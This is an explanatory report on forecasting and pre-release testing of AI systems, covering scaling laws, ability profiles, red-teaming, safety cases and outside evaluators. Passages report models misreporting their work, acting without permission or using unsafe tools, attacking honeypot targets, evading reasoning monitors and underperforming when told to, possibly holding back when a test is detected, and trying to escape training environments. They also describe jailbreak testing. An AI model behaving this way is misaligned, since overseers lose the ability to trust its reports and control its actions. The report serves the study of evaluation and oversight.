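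The cases differ in how the error came to light. Zillow's losses forced it to act within months. Hospitals had the records they needed to check the sepsis model, but the Michigan study came three years after its release. The programmers could not have found their error by paying closer attention, because only a controlled experiment could reveal it. OpenAI received warnings and did not act on them in time. Learning from use would have worked quite well for Zillow, slowly for the hospitals and not at all for the programmers.

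The four cases also differ in who bore the consequences. Zillow bore most of its own loss, while patients bore the risk of a missed diagnosis and Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had not agreed to. Zillow was also the quickest to stop. That fits the argument that developers are more careful when the losses are their own, but four cases with so many other differences can't establish it.

The cases also can't show how often assumed performance turns out badly. Journalists and researchers write about failures, and hardly anyone publishes an article about a hospital that installed an untested scheduling program and had no trouble with it. Raji and colleagues' 283 failures are good evidence of the ways AI systems fail, but almost no evidence of how likely the next system is to fail, because nobody knows how many deployments they came from. The failure rate would be 28 percent if there were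 1,000 deployments, and about 0.3 percent if there were 100,000.

Researchers could estimate that chance by choosing which deployments to study before anyone knows how they turned out. The 2026 study of Epic's revised model came close to this, because it covered consecutive patients from the moment each health system switched the model on, and it reported a success. But all four systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients and were willing to have researchers check it. The least is known about deployments where the health system did no validation of its own, which Wong and colleagues note are common.

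## Can an AI system's performance be calculated in advance?

A hospital that installs a sepsis model without validating it is assuming that the model will work there. It would be in a much better position if someone could calculate the result, as engineers calculate whether a reactor's fuel will stay cool enough. AI researchers have two kinds of forecast that resemble such a calculation. *Scaling laws* predict a larger model's performance from that of smaller ones, before the larger model is trained. *Ability profiles* use a finished model's test results to predict how it will do on new tasks. A developer may also argue, without a formula, that a new model will behave like an older one that has passed its tests.

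### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* is its average prediction error, calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10 percent, since e^−2.3 ≈ 0.10.

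A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many models. The most common version comes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the formula as

L(N, D) = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other four constants determine how fast the rest of the error shrinks. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, and for a given amount of it, developers get the lowest error at about 20 tokens per parameter.

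If developers use the best ratio, the reducible part of the loss, *L* − *E*, depends only on computing power. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) puts the exponent at 0.178 for the Chinchilla data, so ten times the computing power leaves 10^−0.178, or 66 percent, of the reducible loss. Suppose a small model has a loss of 2.3, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With 1,000 times the computing power, the remaining 0.6 should shrink to 0.6 × 1,000^−0.178 ≈ 0.18, for a total loss of about 1.88. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 10 to 15 percent.

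Nobody derived this curve from a theory of how models learn, so its constants are only as reliable as the fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original estimates, put *A* at 482 instead of 406. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 125, but a joint test of the estimates overwhelmingly rejected the original values. The constants can compensate for one another, so a set of them can fit badly even if one looks acceptable alone. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that flexible statistical methods with no fixed formula fit the Chinchilla data better, although they led to a similar division of computing power between parameters and data.

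Prediction errors tend to grow with distance from the fitted data. In four comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was roughly three to seven times larger far outside the fitted range than within it. A modified formula cut the error far outside the range by 84 percent in one comparison but by only 6 percent in another.

### Why a low loss doesn't settle performance

Buyers need to know how well a model does a particular task, such as summarising a patient's notes for a hospital. The hospital can't tell this from a loss of 1.88, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text.

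Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one attempt in 1,000. At 80 percent per step it will complete 11 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. A tester who makes 100 attempts with each model would probably see no successes from the weakest one and conclude that it was far from able to do the task. The stronger models' success would then seem sudden, which researchers call *emergence*. Scoring each step separately can reveal the gradual improvement, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that task performance remains difficult to forecast even with carefully chosen measures. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, and on others performance falls before it rises.

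### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast both loss and performance. The company used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It averaged −log(pass rate) over the problems and found that this average fell roughly as a power law as computing power increased. For example, if the average is 2.3 for a small model, equivalent to a pass rate of 10 percent, and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power, it will be 0.29 after three such increases, or a pass rate of 75 percent. Like the later forecasts of rare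 behaviour, this method relies on sampling many answers to each problem, so that even occasional successes are counted.

The company divided all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast was very accurate for the third easiest group, the one it chose to plot, and almost as good for four of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise it had no pass rate to extrapolate. The forecast therefore covered things that much smaller models could already do sometimes, and couldn't show whether GPT-4 would gain an ability they lacked. That is often what a developer most needs to know about a dangerous ability. Extrapolation can also fail when a trend reverses, as it did on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Performance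 had fallen as models got larger, but GPT-4 did better, so extending the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, so it could not have adjusted the curve to match the result. But outsiders can't repeat the calculation because OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it.

### How often does task performance follow a curve?

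*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

Small choices by the experimenters could change the results. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one set of training data seemed better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared results on ten tasks shared by two studies. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study seemed to show no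 trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

An irregular curve can therefore result from the experiment itself, and the 39 percent success rate describes only one set of models and tasks. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results, with an average error below three percentage points in forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times more computing power than those used to fit the curve. The researchers fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points better than guessing. These results are compatible with the others if forecasts are most accurate for small increases in computing power and for tasks that the smaller models can already partly do.

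A close fit to past results is weak evidence that a forecast will hold. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes using the first 80,000 steps of a model's training to forecast its performance at the final step, 1.4 million. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, every method fitted the early results well. But the forecast based on loss was about nine percentage points too high, while one based on a measure tailored to the task was off by 0.3 points.

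### Ability profiles

Scaling laws treat a task as a single score. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead presents 18 scales for rating what each question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters.

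Next, they ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the question demands level 4.

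A small DeepSeek model, for example, had levels of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 for quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. It answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly on GSM8K, where a typical question demands only levels 2, 1 and 0. On the harder version of OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 or 5, it scored 13.3 percent. GPQA could also be labelled a "reasoning benchmark", but it demands less reasoning than OlymMATH and much more scientific knowledge, and the model scored only 59.1 percent on it.

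For the actual forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each model, which turns a question's demand ratings into a probability of success. They measured its accuracy by AUC, here the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model answers correctly than to one it gets wrong. The 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), compares it with two predictors that work from the text of the question:

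| Questions | AUC using demand ratings | AUC using a fine-tuned language model | AUC using word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings help most when the questions are unfamiliar. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about four percentage points on new benchmarks. But forecasts for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, were much less reliable on new benchmarks. Their AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the battery contains too few very hard questions. Today's best models are far more capable than o1, so they would probably fail even fewer of the questions, leaving less data for forecasting their failures.

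Microsoft took part in the research, and its article *ADeLe* claims about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and is not the share of correct predictions. AUC and accuracy can differ a lot. For example, o1 answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted that it would succeed would be right 84 percent of the time but have an AUC of only 0.5.

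### Matching profiles to jobs

Most employers don't have thousands of sample tasks to rate. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) instead asked employees about their work. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each one, divided 100 points among the five mental abilities that mattered most. After quality checks, 410 responses remained.

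The researchers also estimated the profiles of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI, using 19,535 benchmark questions. They combined each profile with the employees' weights to calculate a suitability score. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems changed little, because employees gave a lot of weight to planning, memory and language in almost every activity.

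To validate the profiles, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 AI systems with abilities they had chosen, then used the method to estimate those abilities. The estimated patterns of strengths and weaknesses correlated with the true ones at 0.92. But the simulated systems were built on the method's own assumptions, so this check can't show that the assumptions hold for real systems. Prunty and colleagues also found that employees recruited through companies weighted the abilities much as those recruited online did. The researchers did not check whether systems with higher scores did the work better.

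The scores also don't show whether a system is good enough for a job, because employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the job required. Suppose two abilities matter equally, and one system has levels of 4 and 1 while another has 2 and 2. The study's default method multiplies the levels and takes the square root, so both systems score 2. If the job needs at least level 2 in both abilities, only the second system can do it.

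The profiles also describe models without tools, and a program that tracks warehouse stock might make up for a model's weakness at that task. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, which is reasonable.

### Arguing from a similar model

A developer who has tested one model thoroughly may want to release its successor after only a brief check, arguing that the two are nearly the same. Airbus relied on this kind of argument for the reinforced A380 wing, and it could say exactly which parts had changed and what the change should do. A developer who retrains a model usually can't be so specific.

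The best support for the argument comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even if their size and architecture differ. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the developer has changed the pretraining data, equal losses no longer justify inferring similar abilities.

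Training after that stage can also make two models that started out alike perform differently. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after its further training, which would support a developer's claim that such training changes little. But Zhou and colleagues found clear gains in logical reasoning among models trained to work through problems step by step, including some small ones. A developer therefore needs evidence about the effect of the particular training it used.

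A brief check may include too few questions to show whether a new model performs worse than the old one. If the old model gives acceptable answers to 95 percent of questions and the new one to 90 percent, a comparison using a separate set of 100 questions for each would detect the fall only about a quarter of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Finding no significant difference would therefore be weak evidence that the new model performs as well as the old one.

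Small losses can also add up over several releases. Suppose a model must succeed 90 percent of the time, the original scored 95, and the developer accepts any successor within two points of the model before it. After three releases that each lost two points, the score would be 89, below the requirement, even though each model had passed its comparison. It is safer to compare each new model with the requirement and with the last model that had a full test.

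Like Ariane 5's reference unit, an unchanged AI model may need new tests if its surroundings change. For example, a chatbot that gives a wrong command does no damage until someone connects it to a computer that can carry the command out.

### How the methods compare with an engineer's calculation

Reactor codes had to meet four conditions before they could reasonably replace a test of the whole system. The AI methods meet them only in part:

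| Method | Known mechanism | Validation near the conditions of use | Stated uncertainty | Errors on the safe side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law for loss | No, a fitted curve | Good for loss itself | Possible, but grows with distance | Not built in |
| Scaling law for a task | No | Good for some tasks over short distances | Often misleading if based on the fit alone | Not built in |
| Ability profile | Partly, since it links failures to demands | Fair on new benchmarks, untested on jobs | Yes, as probabilities of success | Not built in |
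| Similar model | Only if the effect of the change is understood | Depends on the older model's tests | Only if the developer measures the difference | Possible, by requiring a larger margin |

The last condition is harder to meet for AI than for a reactor. Hotter fuel is always worse, so engineers can be pessimistic by assuming a high temperature. For an AI model, the pessimistic assumption depends on the decision. A hospital that needs accurate summaries should worry about forecasts of performance that are too high, like the one for HellaSwag, while a developer who fears that a model could carry out cyberattacks should worry about forecasts that are too low.

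The developer therefore needs a low estimate to decide what to promise customers and a high one to decide how securely to isolate the model. A fitted curve can't supply the high estimate for tasks that smaller models have never completed, like the hardest problems that OpenAI left out. The cautious choice is to isolate the new model as if it will succeed at these tasks, and then test whether it does.

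## How are AI systems tested before release?

Since nobody can reliably calculate what a new AI model will be able to do, its developer has to test it. A *pre-deployment evaluation* consists of these tests and people's judgment of the results before they put the system to use. Evaluators may want to know whether a system is good enough at its job, such as summarising patients' notes for a hospital, or whether it could do something dangerous. A test that suits the first purpose can be badly misleading for the second.

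### From claim to decision

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, show the usual steps. An evaluation starts with a claim, and with the harm or use that makes the claim matter. For Astra, the harm was an attack on well-protected computer systems. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can do either of these things:

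- find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working code to exploit them, without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Next, evaluators choose tasks that are relevant to the claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, describes ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 percent, but its training data may have included information about these flaws. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two *zero-days*, flaws that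 the software's maintainers did not know about.

Evaluators should set the pass mark before they see any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose one the system has already met. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, offers two approaches when there is no agreed standard. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, or compare the system with its predecessor, with similar products or with people doing the same work. A hospital might require its summarising software never to invent a drug allergy in testing, and to leave out no more than a junior doctor would. OpenAI's Critical threshold is harder to apply because it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

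The evaluators then try to elicit the model's best performance, a step called *elicitation*, and score the results. Scoring can also go wrong. OpenAI found that the public grading program for one of its security tests could not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to investigate the cause of each crash. In another test, ExploitGym, a model succeeds only if it retrieves a secret by running its own code on the target, and a separate AI judge confirms that it did not take a shortcut.

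Finally, people have to judge what the scores mean and decide what to do. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. A model that scores high for a dangerous ability may still be released, but it may need stronger safeguards first.

### Capability, behaviour, safeguards and the whole product

Developers run several kinds of test on the same model, and each needs a different set-up:

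| Subject of the test | What evaluators want to know | Usual set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do | Safeguards off, good tools, several attempts |
| Behaviour | What the model tends to do | Realistic tasks, some with a temptation to break the rules |
| Safeguards | Whether anyone can get past them | Skilled attackers, human or automated |
| Whole product | Whether the complete system is fit for its purpose | The version customers will use, with its tools and filters |

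The way a test is set up can greatly change the result. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 percent of requests to write code demonstrating that a flaw could be exploited. With the looser restrictions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security workers, it completed 92 percent. The lower figure helps predict what an ordinary customer will get, but is of very little use for predicting what the model could do for someone who stole it or got round the safeguards.

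OpenAI tested behaviour by adding "honeypots" to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. These were tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests according to *Path to Astra*, or 48 percent according to the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra never tried, which is a large improvement on either figure, but by the rule of three, a hundred tests without an attempt would rule out only rates above about 3 percent, and only for that kind of temptation. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its report to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

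The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a less favourable result in its own tests. Astra departed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to an AFP report in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. The two findings could both be correct if Astra is less likely than its predecessors to break safety rules in some situations and more likely in others. But the difference makes it hard to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model" without asking which tests it refers to.

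Tests of the whole product need the most realistic surroundings. Singapore AISI recommends that evaluators use the system as customers would, with the same tools, filters and memory of past conversations, while isolating it from live services. If a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, evaluators should check that the right customer received the right amount and that the chatbot's account of what it did is true, neither of which a general knowledge test of the model would show.

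### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safer

When a hospital tests software that summarises notes, poor prompts or missing tools make the software look worse than it is. The hospital may reject a good product, but it won't endanger patients by relying on a bad one. When a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, it hopes the model will fail, so the same mistakes make the model look safer than it is, and a careless test gives the most reassuring result.

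Suppose a model can break into a system in 20 percent of its attempts. An evaluator who lets it try once has an 80 percent chance of seeing it fail. With five attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. An attacker can keep trying, so the five-attempt test is a much better measure of the danger.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' safety policies call for evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities. For its hardest cybersecurity tests, OpenAI gave Astra web access, debugging tools, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. Outside biology testers also received a "helpful-only" version of the model. Developers make such versions by leaving out most of the training that teaches a model to refuse requests.

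Even strong elicitation gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, since someone may later find a better prompt or build a better tool. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so, it could avoid detection by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. (The related problem of models that recognise a test affects how far results hold after release.)

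The errors in ExploitBench ran in the opposite direction, because Astra's knowledge of published flaws probably inflated its score. An inflated score is the safer error when a developer is trying to rule out a dangerous ability, but it would be a serious defect in a test meant to show customers how good the model is.

### "Cannot rule out" as a precaution

Developers can deal with this uncertainty by treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical.

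On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a Critical level. Preliminary results and expert opinion made this plausible enough to act on, though they did not establish it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training.

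A missed danger could have led to an irreversible attack, which would have been worse than losing mainly time and money to a false alarm. The precaution was still expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training, a longer delay to the largest planned run, and monitoring that added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Some of these measures were also a response to the July breach at Hugging Face, so Astra's possible Critical rating does not fully explain them.

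In a later test, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a browser and combining them into a successful attack. OpenAI's experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

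On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The outside evidence was more mixed. In tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Two successes in OpenAI's laboratory are also a small sample for a claim about "many" systems. The evidence is still a good reason to apply the stronger safeguards, even if a court might find it insufficient, because the two successes are very difficult to explain if the model lacks the ability.

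OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. It restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The Critical designation therefore made the model's release depend on the safeguards.

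### A direct test of help for novices

Astra's developers could test its hacking ability by letting it attack software. Biological risk is harder to test, because one of the main fears is that a model could help an untrained person carry out dangerous laboratory work. Language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, and many people have assumed that they would therefore give useful help in the laboratory.

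In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use routinely and that is not known to cause disease.

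The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

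Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without language models and 40 percent with them. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect they expected, but weak evidence that the models made no difference.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with language models, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also got further through the steps of most tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis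 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

The novices often failed to get good help from the models. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice could not easily recognise these errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people who had language models came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

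The trial tested realistic use rather than the worst case. The participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40 percent of those in the model group never gave a model a photograph of their work. A determined person with more practice might have got more help from the same models. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

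The models are also old. Participants mostly worked with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Astra later got the highest score that SecureBio, a non-profit evaluator, had seen on the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests Hong and colleagues had used to select their models. But it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test and worse on a third. Nobody can infer from these scores how much Astra would help a novice, because the trial mainly showed that written tests are a poor guide to that. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the trial with current models.

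The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and Sentinel Bio funded the trial, and each had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also limited the scope for bias by preregistering the trial and keeping the people who assessed the results unaware of who had used a language model.

### How developers test safeguards

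If a model may have a dangerous ability, its developer needs to know how well the safeguards prevent people from using that ability. Evaluators test the safeguards by attacking them. A prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse is called a *jailbreak*, and organised attempts to find weaknesses in the safeguards are called *red-teaming*.

On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so Astra's 8.5 percent failure rate does not show how often it fails in ordinary use. A patient attacker who makes many attempts could also succeed more often than that. OpenAI therefore also runs tests in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt.

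Besides the model's own refusals, other programs scan conversations and block dangerous answers. Suppose such a filter, used alone, would miss 5 percent of the jailbreaks in this test. If the model and the filter fail independently, 0.085 × 0.05, or about 0.4 percent, of the jailbreaks would succeed. But if every jailbreak that the filter misses also gets past the model, 5 percent would succeed. OpenAI trains the biology filters separately from the model's refusals to make such shared failures less likely, but only a test of all the layers together can show whether this works.

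For that kind of test, OpenAI let its attackers see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which outsiders can't see. One part of the automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Known jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on ExploitBench, but the search found new ones that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI fixed these and kept looking. It expects that some jailbreaks will always exist, so it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

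Evaluators also have to count the legitimate requests that safeguards block, because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent on safety. Astra gave safe replies to 99.8 percent of the most serious biology prompts, up from 94.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless biology prompts wrongly refused doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's employees use new models before customers do, which is a kind of test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and designed new tests based on those failures.

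In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. The model was better than earlier ones in some ways, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had got worse in two. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. The newsletter thezvi reports her account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base.

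These were failures of behaviour, so tighter limits on cybersecurity requests would not have fixed them. Misreporting is also a particular problem for evaluators, who often rely on a model's account of its own work to find out what went wrong.

In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version. Passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This seems similar to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new fault may have been milder or rarer, but outsiders would need the pass mark and both models' scores to tell whether OpenAI had applied the same standard, which is why it is useful to publish a pass mark in advance.

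### What a safety case adds

A developer deciding whether to release a system may have hundreds of test scores but no clear explanation of why they show that the risk is acceptable. A *safety case*, an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe, provides that explanation. The idea comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

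OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extended the idea to training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. This makes sense after the Hugging Face breach, in which models caused harm before any release. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

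A developer might argue that a model in training will not damage outside systems because the model is unlikely to try, its isolated environment would stop it, and monitors would catch an escape in time. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can then look for the weakest one. In August, for example, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and gave staff another 30 minutes to dismiss a likely serious violation before they had to pause the activity. The developer would have to explain why an hour is short enough to prevent damage.

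The reviewer should also question the monitoring, which relies partly on reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and Astra attempted fewer violations overall in OpenAI's tests. Still, an argument that depends on the monitors gets weaker if each new model is better at evading them.

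OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge unpredictably. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also considered it responsible to train advanced models without live internet access, and had its strongest models continually try to escape the training environment.

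Those attempts address the untested belief in containment that led to the Hugging Face breach. But the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and a well-organised argument can make thin evidence look strong. The method works best when someone with no stake in the outcome can see the evidence and reject the case.

### Outside evaluators

Government bodies, non-profits and companies test models for developers. The government bodies include Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. METR and SecureBio are non-profits, and Irregular is a company. These outside testers bring specialist knowledge and can think of tests that the developer missed, but they generally depend on the developer for access.

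Independent evaluators get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard called AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

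Lack of time is worse in a test for dangerous abilities than in an ordinary product test. An evaluator with four days will try fewer prompts and tools to elicit an ability, and so is more likely to conclude that the model lacks it. SecureBio did have good access in other respects, including the helpful-only version of Astra, so the high scores it reported are informative, but the low ones could partly reflect the lack of time.

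Most of these evaluators also have some reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledges that access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". In September, Anthropic arranged for staff from the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company, with access like an employee's. This access should allow a much deeper evaluation than four days with a model, but Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products, which gives it more to lose from an unwelcome result.

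Competent evaluators can disagree even without such pressures. thezvi reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, whereas OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline and SecureBio's results were mixed. AISI placed the model among the most capable at cybersecurity, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model sometimes held back because it detected that it was being tested. The evaluators may also have measured different skills. Until the cause is known, a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability should give more weight to the highest credible result than to the average.

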